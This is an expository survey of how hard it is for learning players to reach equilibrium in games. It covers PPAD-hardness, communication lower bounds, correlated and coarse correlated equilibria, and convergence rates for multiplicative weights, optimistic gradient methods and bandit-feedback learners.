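The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is, roughly, that equilibrium in a large network game stays hard to find even if a small fraction of the players may be far from a best response. In April 2026, *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* pointed out that hardness results based on this conjecture would show nothing if it were false. An internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture in September, and the proof appears in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) as a "quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". "Quasilinear" means that the proof makes problems only slightly larger, so Golowich's bound should now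 depend on PPAD-ETH alone.

In October, however, a related assumption, the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. It holds that solving 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of simple logical conditions on n variables, takes time that grows like 2^(cn) for some positive c. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm that a Claude model found, and the proof is formalised in Lean. OpenAI refuted it independently.

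PPAD-ETH has not yet been refuted. As Deng and colleagues explain, the new algorithms save only logarithmic factors in the exponent, which PPAD-ETH already allows. But a slightly faster 3-SAT algorithm, running in time 2^(n^0.99), would refute PPAD-ETH too, because checking a proposed solution to End-of-Line takes a formula only about as long as the circuits. The new algorithms have had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

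### Learning as communication

Communication bounds don't depend on any unproved conjecture, and they apply even if players have unlimited computing power. Conitzer and Sandholm first used them for learning in two-player games in 2004. *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (Hart and Mansour, 2007) extended the method to many players.

An uncoupled player can learn about the others' payoffs only from what they do, so actions serve as messages. A player with m actions transmits at most log₂ m bits per round, so if a rule finishes in T rounds, each player has sent at most T·log₂ m bits. If every method of finding an equilibrium requires at least B bits in total, then n players need at least

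T ≥ B / (n log₂ m).

For pure equilibria, Hart and Mansour's proof divides the players into two halves and gives each half a list of joint actions of all n players. If the joint action played is on a half's list, everyone in that half earns 2. If it isn't, two players in that half play matching pennies for a payoff of 1, so at least one of them wants to switch. A joint action is therefore a pure equilibrium exactly when it is on both lists. With two actions per player, there are 2ⁿ joint actions, and a classic theorem shows that two parties may need 2ⁿ bits to find out whether their lists overlap. Each player's action conveys only one bit per round, so 30 players may need at least 36 million rounds, and 40 players 27 billion.

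The bound remains exponential, at order 2^(n/2) bits, in games with four actions per player where every sequence of profitable switches must end at a pure equilibrium. Reaching an equilibrium can therefore be hard even when one is guaranteed to exist.

For exact mixed equilibria, Hart and Mansour modify Jordan's game so that player 1's equilibrium probability depends on the average of 2^(n−2) numbers in player 2's payoff table. Each number can take two values, and every combination gives a different equilibrium. Player 1 therefore needs 2^(n−2) bits of information that only player 2 has at the start. *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) notes as a weakness that the equilibrium probabilities in this example take exponentially many digits to write down. An approximate equilibrium would not need that many digits, and Hart and Mansour acknowledge that their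 method cannot handle approximate equilibria.

Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, closed this gap. They proved that, for a small constant ε, n players with two actions each must exchange a number of bits exponential in n, even if they randomise and a fraction ε of them may remain dissatisfied. For two players with N actions each, they proved a lower bound that is a power of N. Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, raised this to N^(2−o(1)), where o(1) goes to zero as N grows.

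That bound is almost the highest possible, because one player could send the other its whole table of N² payoffs. Players who see only each other's actions need nearly N² rounds. The bound falls to nearly N rounds if they see each other's entire mixed strategies, because each round then conveys about N numbers.

For two players, communication alone does not rule out a polynomial number of rounds, but it does rule out the speed that learners achieve in zero-sum games. For those games, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* gives a guarantee for a smoothed form of fictitious play, with a number of rounds that grows only like log N for fixed ε. Going from 1,000 actions to a million doubles log N but multiplies N² by a million. With many players, communication is a much more serious obstacle because the bound is exponential.

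### Why correlated equilibrium is faster

The exponential bounds are not caused by the size of the payoff tables, which grows exponentially with the number of players n. Hart and Mansour show that players can find an exact correlated equilibrium of the same kind of game by communicating a number of bits polynomial in n and in the length of the payoffs. The players all run the same algorithm, which repeatedly proposes mixed strategies, and each player announces its expected payoff.

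Simple learners can also get close to correlated equilibrium, but they need a stronger form of low regret than the one used so far. For every pair of actions b and b′, a player would have gained little by replacing b with b′ every time it played b. If all players satisfy this condition, the record of their joint play is an approximate correlated equilibrium. With full-information feedback, standard algorithms need on the order of (m log m)/ε² rounds for m actions per player, however many players there are. Ignoring constants, that is about 550 rounds for two actions and ε = 0.05.

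The reason is in the definition. Let Q be a distribution over joint actions. It is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every pair of actions b and b′,

Σ Q(b, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum is over the other players' actions a₋ᵢ. These conditions are linear in Q, and each involves only one player's payoffs. A player can therefore satisfy its own conditions approximately by keeping its regret low, whatever the others do. Nash equilibrium adds the requirement that players randomise independently, so Q must be a product x₁(a₁)·x₂(a₂)·…·xₙ(aₙ). That condition is not linear, and no player can enforce it alone.

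Suppose two players earn 2 and 1 if both choose A, 1 and 2 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If they alternate between both choosing A and both choosing B, the record of play is a correlated equilibrium in which each earns 1.5 on average. Each chooses A half the time, but if they did so independently, each would earn only 0.75 on average and could get 1 by always choosing its favourite action. Averaging each player's actions separately loses the coordination between them. This doesn't matter in zero-sum games, where low regret also brings the averages close to Nash equilibrium.

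Two players also need less communication to reach an approximate correlated equilibrium than an approximate Nash equilibrium. *Bounds for the Communication Complexity of Two-Player Approximate Correlated Equilibria* (Ko and Schvartzman, 2017) gives a method that uses about N/ε² bits, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with nearly N² for Nash at small constant ε. The contrast depends somewhat on what we count. *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Hart and Nisan) counts the payoffs an algorithm must look up, and shows that an efficient algorithm has to both randomise and accept an approximate answer. Hart and Mansour's method avoids this restriction because players can compute expected payoffs over exponentially many joint actions without that computation being counted.

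### Equilibria of the repeated game

Players who remember earlier rounds have more equilibria to choose from, which makes an equilibrium easy to compute when there are two players. In 2005, Michael Littman and Peter Stone gave a polynomial-time algorithm for two players who care about their long-run average payoff. It follows the folk theorem's construction. It uses linear programming to find each player's minmax payoff, then finds a cycle of cells in the payoff matrix that gives both players more. They treat games without such a cycle separately.

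Two uncoupled players could use this algorithm without violating any of the bounds above. They would spend the first rounds transmitting their payoff tables through their actions, then compute the same equilibrium and play it. This works if both follow the rule, but a player might gain by misreporting its payoffs.

Borgs, Chayes and colleagues proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2008) that the problem becomes hard again with three or more players. Their proof adds a third player to a two-player game. In each round, the third player names one of the other two and an alternative action for that player. If switching to that action would have raised the named player's payoff in the original game, the named player transfers the gain to the third player. If it would have lowered the payoff, the third player transfers the loss to the named player. These transfers are the only payoffs in the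 new game.

Either of the original players can avoid losing on average by playing a best response to the other, so neither loses in an equilibrium of the repeated game. The payments sum to zero, so the third player cannot profit. But the third player could profit in any round in which one of the original players could gain by switching. The original players must therefore be close to an equilibrium of their own game in most rounds, and finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

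Part of the difficulty is again that two players punishing a third must randomise independently. Borgs and colleagues show that even approximating the harshest punishment is then NP-hard. If the two could share random choices that the third could not see, linear programming would find the harshest punishment. Halpern, Pass and Seeman later used this observation to find approximate equilibria efficiently for players with limited computing power, who use encryption to coordinate punishments in secret.

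### Small games and typical games

All these bounds describe how the worst case grows as games get larger, so we can infer very little from them about the small games in most experiments. In a three-by-three game, a computer can find an equilibrium by checking all 49 ways to choose which actions each player uses. A ten-by-ten game has about a million combinations, which is still manageable.

Communication is not an obstacle in small games either. Every payoff in Shapley's game is 0, 1 or 2, and each player has three actions. Players who have agreed on a code could therefore each use their actions to send one payoff per round, and both would know the full payoff tables after nine rounds. So fictitious play and GIGA-WoLF cycle in that game because of how they use the information they get, not because of complexity.

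Large random games can also be easy to solve. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta proved in 2007 that a two-player game with independent random payoffs usually has an equilibrium in which both players use only a few actions, so a search that starts with the smallest sets of actions finds one quickly. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) cites a 2025 algorithm that takes polynomial time on average for random games in which every payoff is 0 or 1.

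But real games have structure, and Chen, Deng and Teng showed that finding a Nash equilibrium remains hard after small random changes to a structured game's payoffs, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of PPAD efficiently. Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues later proved hardness for changes of constant size.

Hart and Mansour studied random n-player games in which a fair coin toss decides which of a player's two actions is better against each combination of the others' actions. They proved that players need on the order of 2ⁿ bits of communication on average to find a pure equilibrium or establish that there is none. The proof uses the games without a pure equilibrium, where players have to rule out every joint action, so it doesn't show that finding an equilibrium is slow when one exists.

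## Finite-time guarantees when players see expected payoffs

The hardness results concern general-sum games, so they do not rule out fast learning in games with more structure. In zero-sum games and potential games, simple uncoupled rules have guarantees that hold after a stated number of rounds if players have full-information feedback, meaning that they learn the expected payoff of each of their actions after every round.

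### From low regret to equilibrium

The zero-sum guarantees rest on an identity between regret, which a player can keep low alone, and the exploitability gap, which depends on both players. Let A be the row player's payoff matrix, xₜ and yₜ the strategies in round t, and x̄ and ȳ their averages over T rounds. The row player earns S = Σ xₜᵀAyₜ in total, and the column player earns −S. Always playing action i would have earned the row player Σ(Ayₜ)ᵢ = T(Aȳ)ᵢ. The regrets are therefore

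row player: T·maxᵢ(Aȳ)ᵢ − S

column player: S − T·minⱼ(x̄ᵀA)ⱼ.

When we add them, S cancels. Dividing by T leaves

maxᵢ(Aȳ)ᵢ − minⱼ(x̄ᵀA)ⱼ,

which is the exploitability gap of the average strategies. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (2026) credits this link to Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*, who also obtained a short proof of the minimax theorem from their analysis.

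The multiplicative weights algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all actions. After each round, it multiplies the probability of action i by exp(ηrᵢ), where rᵢ is the action's expected payoff and η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This amounts to applying softmax to the running payoff totals used in fictitious play.

To bound the regret, give each of m actions a weight of 1/m and leave out the rescaling. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the logarithm of the total weight rises in each round by at most η times the player's expected payoff plus η²/2. But the total weight is at least the weight of the best action, whose logarithm is η times that action's total payoff, minus ln m. Comparing the two gives

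regret ≤ (ln m)/η + ηT/2.

With η = √(2 ln m/T), the bound is √(2T ln m), so if both players have m actions, the gap of their average strategies is at most 2√(2 ln m/T). This bound on the gap falls to 0.1 after about 560 rounds in matching pennies and 5,500 rounds in a game with a thousand actions per player. This η requires knowing T in advance, but a shrinking step size gives the same rate with a larger constant.

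### Why the strategies spiral outwards

The identity gives no information about the strategies in use. Suppose both players in matching pennies use multiplicative weights with η = 0.5, and the column player starts slightly off equilibrium.

| Round | Row player shows heads | Column player shows heads | Gap of the strategies in this round | Gap of the averages so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
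| 5 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 13 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| 17 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.14 |

In continuous time, play would follow a closed curve. If p and q are the players' probabilities of heads, the product p(1−p)q(1−q) stays constant, here at 0.06. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove a general version for "follow the regularised leader", a family of rules, including multiplicative weights, that maximise total past payoff minus a penalty for extreme strategies. In a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium (one that uses every action), almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

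Their proof relies on a quantity like the product above that never changes, which keeps the differences between the actions' totals bounded. It also uses the fact that the motion preserves volume in the space of these differences, so a region of starting points can't shrink to an equilibrium. If no equilibrium uses every action, play approaches the smallest face of the strategy set that contains all the equilibria and generally keeps moving there. Average regret in continuous time falls like 1/t, faster than the best general rate for play in rounds, so play can cycle forever even when average regret is very low.

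When players update in separate rounds instead of continuously, play drifts outwards. Each step follows a tangent to the closed curve, which bends inwards, so the step ends outside it. In the table, the product p(1−p)q(1−q) falls from 0.060 to 0.026. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that play moves away from interior equilibria and towards the boundary, even if the players use different or shrinking step sizes. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) shows the same contrast with continuous time for any constant step size.

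The average strategies can still converge while this happens. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) studies a gradient rule with a fixed step size in two-by-two games with an interior equilibrium. From some round on, at least one player always uses a pure strategy. Each rotation takes longer than the last by a roughly constant amount, so T rounds contain only about √T rotations. Each rotation adds a bounded amount of regret, so total regret is of order √T. Fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors has the same rate because its runs also lengthen.

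### Counting the latest payoff twice

Optimistic methods add a small correction. If rₜ is the list of a player's expected payoffs in round t, the player updates its strategy with

2rₜ − rₜ₋₁

instead of rₜ. This is rₜ plus the latest change in payoffs, so the player in effect expects the next payoffs to equal the last ones and corrects the forecast afterwards. It is a round-by-round version of the extrapolation that made play converge in Jordan's game.

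To see why this damps the rotation in matching pennies, let a and b be the logarithms of the row and column players' odds of showing heads. Near the equilibrium, multiplicative weights changes a by ηb and b by −ηa in each round. This moves the point (a, b) at right angles to the line joining it to the equilibrium, so its distance from the equilibrium grows by a fraction of about η²/2. The correction adds η times the latest change in b to the row player's step. Since that change was about −ηa, the correction is about −η²a, which moves a towards its equilibrium value. The column player's correction is likewise about −η²b. Together, the corrections reduce the distance by a fraction of about η², twice the growth they counteract. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5 per cent per round without the correction and eventually shrinks by 0.5 per cent per round with it.

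With the correction, and an ordinary update after round 1, the gap in the table's example is 0.25 in round 5, 0.11 in round 9, 0.04 in round 13 and 0.01 in round 17.

The same correction improves the rate for average strategies from 1/√T to 1/T. A player's forecast is wrong only by as much as its payoffs have changed, and they change only when the opponent changes strategy. The regret bound for an optimistic player adds a term for forecast errors and subtracts a term for changes in the player's own strategy. With a small enough step size, the term subtracted for each player offsets the term added for the other, and the sum of the regrets stays bounded no matter how many rounds are played.

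Suppose two players with m and n actions use optimistic multiplicative weights with step size η = 1/8, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. An inequality in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) implies that their regrets add up to at most 8(ln m + ln n).

| Actions per player | Rounds for a gap of 0.01, multiplicative weights | Rounds for a gap of 0.01, optimistic version |
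|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 550,000 | 11,000 |

These are upper bounds for the average strategies. The correction helps even fictitious play. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) proves that optimistic fictitious play has constant regret in two-by-two zero-sum games.

It also helps if the players take turns updating. If the column player responds to the row player's new strategy instead of its old one, plain gradient play near the equilibrium of matching pennies goes round an ellipse without drifting outwards. Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026), in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*, prove that the average strategies have a gap of at most 15/(2ηT) in every zero-sum matrix game, where η is the step size, and they checked the proof in Lean. However, the theorem allows only small steps, which make the bound larger, if the chosen equilibrium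 plays some action rarely or if an unused action is only slightly worse than those in use. In matching pennies the guarantee is about 85/T, compared with 11/T for optimistic multiplicative weights, and in other games the constant can be arbitrarily large. The strategies played in each round need not converge, and Nan and colleagues give a two-by-two game in which the gap of these strategies does not go to zero at any step size.

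### Rates for the strategies in use

The gradient version of the correction is optimistic gradient descent-ascent, or OGDA. Each player keeps a base strategy x̂. It plays

xₜ = Π(x̂ₜ + ηrₜ₋₁),

where Π moves a point to the nearest valid strategy, and then updates the base to

x̂ₜ₊₁ = Π(x̂ₜ + ηrₜ).

Away from the boundary, this is the same as using 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁. The method needs one round of play per update, whereas the extragradient method needs two evaluations of the payoffs. Unlike the extragradient method, it also keeps regret low against arbitrary opponents.

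Leonid Popov proposed an optimistic method of this kind in 1980 and proved that its last iterate converges in the limit. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) reports that few people knew of this result and that researchers later proved weaker ones. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) gave the first such proof for optimistic multiplicative weights. It showed that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equilibrium falls until play is near the equilibrium, and that each further step then brings play closer. The proof requires a unique equilibrium and a very small step size.

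Wei and colleagues proved a linear rate, which in optimisation means that the error shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per round. They start from an inequality in which the squared distance to equilibrium, plus a small correction, falls each round by an amount proportional to the squared movement. This alone would still allow play to stall far from equilibrium if the players barely moved. To rule this out, they show that every zero-sum matrix game has a constant C > 0 such that the players' incentive to move is at least C times their distance from the set of equilibria. Players far from equilibrium must therefore move a lot, which brings them much closer to it.

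The theorem for OGDA guarantees that the squared distance after t rounds is at most 64 times its initial value, divided by (1 + c)ᵗ, where c is 16η²C²/81 for small C. The result holds from any starting point, even if the game has many equilibria. For optimistic multiplicative weights, Wei and colleagues proved a linear rate only for games with a unique equilibrium. In June 2026 Orabona, with help from ChatGPT on the key step, proved convergence in the limit without that condition, but did not prove a rate.

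In Wei and colleagues' simulation of a random 32-by-32 game, both methods eventually converged at a linear rate, and OGDA was usually faster. But the constants in that rate depend on the payoffs, and a random game is unlikely to show how slow convergence can be.

### Learners that do not forget

In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024) found a family of two-by-two games in which the constant matters a great deal. The table gives the amount the row player pays the column player, where δ is a small positive number.

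| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.5 + δ | 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top with probability 1/(1+δ) and the column player chooses Left slightly less than half the time. Suppose both players use optimistic multiplicative weights and start with equal probability on each action, with δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1. We can approximate their behavior in continuous time.

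1. Right pays the column player more while the row player still uses Bottom, so the column player moves towards Right. The row player responds by moving to Top. When it reaches its equilibrium probability of Top, the column player is choosing Left only about 7 per cent of the time.
2. Left is now the better action for the column player, but only by about 0.01 per round. It takes about 2,600 rounds to get back to one half. Throughout this time Top is better for the row player, whose probability of Bottom falls to about e⁻⁷⁰.
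3. The column player passes one half, and Bottom becomes the better action for the row player. But Top has built up such a large lead in the row player's totals that it takes another 2,600 rounds to disappear. By then the column player chooses Left about 93 per cent of the time, and the gap is about 0.43.

With δ = 0.001, each of the two long stages takes ten times as long, and the gap at the end is about the same. Cai and colleagues prove that for every small enough δ, the gap still exceeds a fixed constant after on the order of 1/δ rounds. So with a fixed step size, there is no bound on the gap of this method's last iterate that depends only on T and the number of actions and goes to zero as T grows.

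This is consistent with the convergence theorems, because play eventually converges for any given δ. But the number of rounds required has no upper limit over all two-by-two games. In this family C is at most about δ, so even the progress per round that Wei and colleagues' theorem guarantees for OGDA shrinks like δ².

OGDA nevertheless avoids the long delay. Once the row player plays Top with probability 1, its base strategy can't move any further toward Top, so Top doesn't build up a lead. When Bottom becomes better, the row player starts to move at once. A similar algorithm uses the same gradients but applies Π to the running total of all past payoffs, and it fails in these games just as multiplicative weights does, which shows that the memory of past payoffs causes the delay. Cai and colleagues report a last-iterate rate of order 1/√T for OGDA, proved in 2022, with a constant that depends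 only on the numbers of actions and the size of the payoffs.

| Method in self-play | Average strategies | Strategies in use, constant may depend on the game | Strategies in use, constant depends only on the game's size and payoff range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 1/√T | No convergence in general | No convergence in general |
| Alternating gradient play | 1/T, with a game-dependent constant | No convergence in general | No convergence in general |
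| Optimistic multiplicative weights | 1/T | Linear if the equilibrium is unique | No rate possible |
| OGDA | 1/T | Linear | 1/√T |

*On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, shows that the bad rounds are not rare. For any large T there is a two-by-two game in which the gap of optimistic multiplicative weights, averaged over the first T rounds, is still of order 1/log T. But in two-by-two games with an interior equilibrium, at least one of the first T rounds has a gap of order T^(−1/6) or less. A program that knows the payoff matrix can find that round and keep the strategies played in it, but independent learners can't, because neither can compute the gap alone.

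*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) lists as an open question whether any method can converge at a linear rate that depends only on the game's dimensions. A lower bound from Fiegel and colleagues shows that if players see only their own rewards, the strategies in use cannot converge even at the 1/√T rate.

### Potential games

In a potential game, when one player switches actions, the change in its payoff equals the change in a function Φ, called the potential, that is the same for all players. So if every player takes a gradient step on its own payoff at the same time, the combined step is a gradient step on Φ, and the players don't need to know Φ to take it.

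Let L be a bound on how fast the gradient of Φ changes as strategies change, and let R be the difference between the highest and lowest values of Φ. With a step size of 1/L, a standard argument from optimisation gives a rate:

1. A joint step of length d raises Φ by at least Ld²/2.
2. After such a step, no player can gain more than 2√2·Ld by changing its strategy, because a player with a large incentive would have moved further.
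3. So each step that ends outside ε-equilibrium raises Φ by more than ε²/(16L).
4. Φ can rise by at most R in total, so after the first round at most 16LR/ε² rounds can be outside ε-equilibrium.

If Φ lies between 0 and 1 and each of N players has m actions, L is at most (N−1)m. For two players with ten actions each and ε = 0.1, the bound is 16,000 rounds. For twenty players with two actions each, it is about 61,000 rounds, even though the payoff table has about a million cells. The players need to know only enough about the size of the game to choose a safe step, and they don't need to know one another's payoffs.

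Fictitious play has no such guarantee. It can take an enormous amount of time to reach equilibrium in potential games because, like the unforgetful learners above, it keeps giving weight to old play, whereas a gradient learner responds to current payoffs.

The guarantee also fits the earlier observation that gradient learners who start close to the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game can take arbitrarily long to reach a pure one. While they stay near the mixed equilibrium, they are already in ε-equilibrium, so those rounds count as successes under the theorem even though both players earn about 5 instead of 10.

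The limit on the step size is necessary. In that game L is 10. If the row player starts with A and the column player with B, a step size of 1/10 takes both to playing each action with probability one half in one round, and they stay there. With a step size of 1/5, they swap actions every round and never match. Larger steps can lead to even worse behavior, and Bailey and Piliouras's 2019 paper cites proofs that multiplicative weights can be chaotic in two-by-two potential games.

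### General-sum games and coarse correlated equilibrium

The regret identity has an extra term when payoffs don't sum to zero. For two players with average strategies x̄ and ȳ, the sum of what each could gain by a best response equals

(sum of the regrets)/T + (average joint payoff in play) − (joint payoff of x̄ against ȳ).

In zero-sum games the last two terms are zero. In other games, players can coordinate from round to round. Averaging each player's strategy separately discards this coordination, and low regret does not make the resulting difference small.

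What low regret does guarantee is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a distribution Q over joint actions such that, for every player i and every fixed action b,

Σ Q(a) [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum is over joint actions a. Players must decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear their recommended action. In a correlated equilibrium, they can decide afterwards. If each player's regret over T rounds is at most εT, no player could have gained more than ε per round by committing to one action. The record of play then satisfies the condition up to ε.

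This condition is much weaker than Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose one of two meeting places and whether to throw away 0.1. Each earns 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise, minus whatever they throw away. A mediator tosses a coin, sends both to the same place and tells both to throw away 0.1, so each earns 0.9. A player who instead commits in advance to one place and keeps the 0.1 meets the other only half the time and earns 0.5 on average. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though throwing away 0.1 is strictly dominated and never happens in a Nash or correlated equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a general result of this kind, in which a coarse correlated equilibrium uses only strictly dominated actions.

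Some algorithms can avoid such outcomes. Under multiplicative weights, the odds of giving up the 0.1 fall each round, multiplied by e^(−0.1η). But the average strategies still don't always approach a Nash equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras's 2019 paper cites a three-by-three game in which even the averages under multiplicative weights don't converge.

Lower regret bounds give faster convergence to the weaker concept, coarse correlated equilibrium. When all players use optimistic multiplicative weights in a general-sum game, each player's regret grows only like a power of log T, a 2021 result that Cai and colleagues cite. The record of play therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria at a rate of about 1/T. For games with several states, *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022) proves a rate of about T^(−3/4). Reducing regret further would not turn these into rates for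 Nash equilibrium, because players with no regret at all can still be in the mediator's arrangement described above.

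## Finite-time guarantees when each player sees only its own reward

The guarantees in the previous section assume that after every round a player learns what each of its actions would have earned on average. Most reinforcement learners see only the reward of the action they took, which is called bandit feedback. With bandit feedback, the players' current strategies provably converge more slowly than the averages of those strategies over time, even in two-by-two zero-sum games.

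### Why exploration conflicts with convergence

A player can estimate the payoffs of all its actions from one reward by dividing the reward by the probability of the action it took and assigning zero to the others. The estimate is right on average but very noisy for rare actions. If the row player in matching pennies shows tails 1 per cent of the time, its estimate for tails is 0 in 99 rounds out of 100 and either 100 or −100 in the other. To learn the payoff of tails with a standard error of 0.1, it needs about 100 plays of tails, which takes about 10,000 rounds.

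A player can keep its regret low while occasionally trying bad actions, because most rounds are still good, but last-iterate convergence requires a good strategy in every round. UCB, one of the bandit algorithms from the tournaments, keeps returning to inferior actions. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* cites a proof that this rules out last-iterate convergence even for a single player in a fixed environment. An algorithm whose strategies converge has to explore less and less, so it learns more slowly as it converges.

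Average strategies don't have this problem. If both players use Exp3-IX, a variant of Exp3 that adds a small number to the denominator of its payoff estimates to keep them from becoming too large, the gap of their average strategies shrinks like T^(−1/2), where T is the number of rounds. For a two-by-two game with payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret bound that Fiegel and colleagues use guarantees a gap below 0.1 after about 850,000 rounds, with 95 per cent probability.

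### The lower bound

Fiegel and colleagues proved that the strategies in use cannot match that rate. In their games, the row player loses 1 to the column player with the probability shown in the table, and otherwise both players receive 0.

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Second | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Only the row player has anything to learn, because the column player's equilibrium strategy is to play each action half the time whatever ε is. The row player should choose its first action with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which is 0.515 if ε = 0.01 and 0.485 if ε = −0.01.

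Suppose the column player chooses its first action with probability 1/2 + δ. The row player then loses with probability 1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε if it plays its first action, and 1/2 − δ/3 if it plays its second. The term containing ε is proportional to δ, so it vanishes when the column player is at equilibrium (δ = 0). The next table shows how many times the row player must play its first action to tell ε = 0.01 from ε = −0.01 with a standard error of half the difference.

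| Column player's probability of its first action | Difference in the row player's chance of losing | Plays needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2,200 |
| 0.6 | 0.004 | 62,000 |
| 0.51 | 0.0004 | 6.25 million |
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |

The column player could help by moving away from one half, but this alone creates a gap of about |δ|/3. The rate follows from weighing the two effects:

1. Suppose the gap in round t is of order t^(−a). Then δ in that round is at most of the same order.
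2. The row player's information about ε after T rounds is proportional to ε² times the sum of the squared δ's, which grows like T^(1−2a). It can therefore detect only values of ε larger than order T^(a−1/2).
3. A row player on the wrong side of one half has a gap of at least |ε|/2. So the gap in round T can be as large as order T^(a−1/2).
4. This is compatible with a gap of order T^(−a) only if a is at most 1/4.

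The exact theorem is that no algorithm can keep the root-mean-square gap over many runs below t^(−1/4)/236 in all these games, even if we ignore any finite number of opening rounds. The proof still works if the players share their random numbers, the row player's actions and all the rewards, as long as the column player's actions stay hidden.

For the average gap over many runs, the bound is T^(−1/3), because occasional large deviations provide more information than constant small ones with the same average size. A column player who always plays its first action in 1 per cent of rounds, and plays its equilibrium strategy in the rest, has the same average deviation as one who plays that action with probability 0.505 in every round. But its average squared deviation, which determines the amount of information, is 100 times as large. A root-mean-square measure gives more weight to large deviations,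 and a guarantee that must hold in every round of a run does not allow them.

The bound also depends on mixed equilibria. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* reports a T^(−1/2) last-iterate rate in games with a unique pure equilibrium, though the constant can be arbitrarily large.

### From the eighth root to the fourth

*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gave the first finite-time guarantee of this kind. Its algorithm resembles Exp3-IX but adds a term to each action's estimated loss that makes rare actions look better. This pulls play towards an equilibrium of a slightly altered game, as the exploration term does in Q-learning. The pull weakens in proportion to t^(−1/8), so the altered equilibrium approaches the true one. With high probability, the gap is of order t^(−1/8) in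 every round, ignoring logarithms. With different settings, the gap averaged over many runs is of order t^(−1/6).

In 2025, Cai and colleagues found a way to turn average strategies into strategies in use. Each player runs a no-regret algorithm in the background and plays the running average of the strategies it proposes. If ȳₜ is the column player's average after t steps and ỹₜ its latest proposal, then

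t·Aȳₜ − (t−1)·Aȳₜ₋₁ = Aỹₜ.

The row player can therefore calculate what its actions would have earned against the hidden proposal and feed this to its background algorithm. If the players have full-information feedback and run optimistic multiplicative weights in the background, the gap of the strategies they actually play shrinks at a rate of (log m)/T, where m is the number of actions per player.

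Under bandit feedback, the players must estimate Aȳₜ, and the formula multiplies their errors by t. To keep those errors small, they have to keep each average fixed for a phase on the order of t⁴ rounds if they explore with probability about 1/t. After t phases, about t⁵ rounds have passed and the gap is about 1/t, so the gap shrinks at a rate of T^(−1/5) over T rounds, with high probability.

Fiegel and colleagues matched their own lower bound with two approaches. In one, both players either explore, by playing a round of Exp3-IX, or exploit, by playing their average strategies from the exploration rounds. When the method is tuned for the average gap, the players explore in round t with probability t^(−1/3). After a million rounds, they have explored about 15,000 times and still explore about once in a hundred rounds. The average gap after T rounds is of order T^(−1/3). With a different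 exploration rate, the root-mean-square gap is of order T^(−1/4).

The two players must explore in the same rounds, so they share one random number at the start and derive the whole schedule from it. If each chose its own exploration rounds, neither would know which of its rewards were informative. The players must also compute averages, which last-iterate methods are supposed to avoid. They learn nothing from the exploitation rounds, which serve only to satisfy the definition of convergence.

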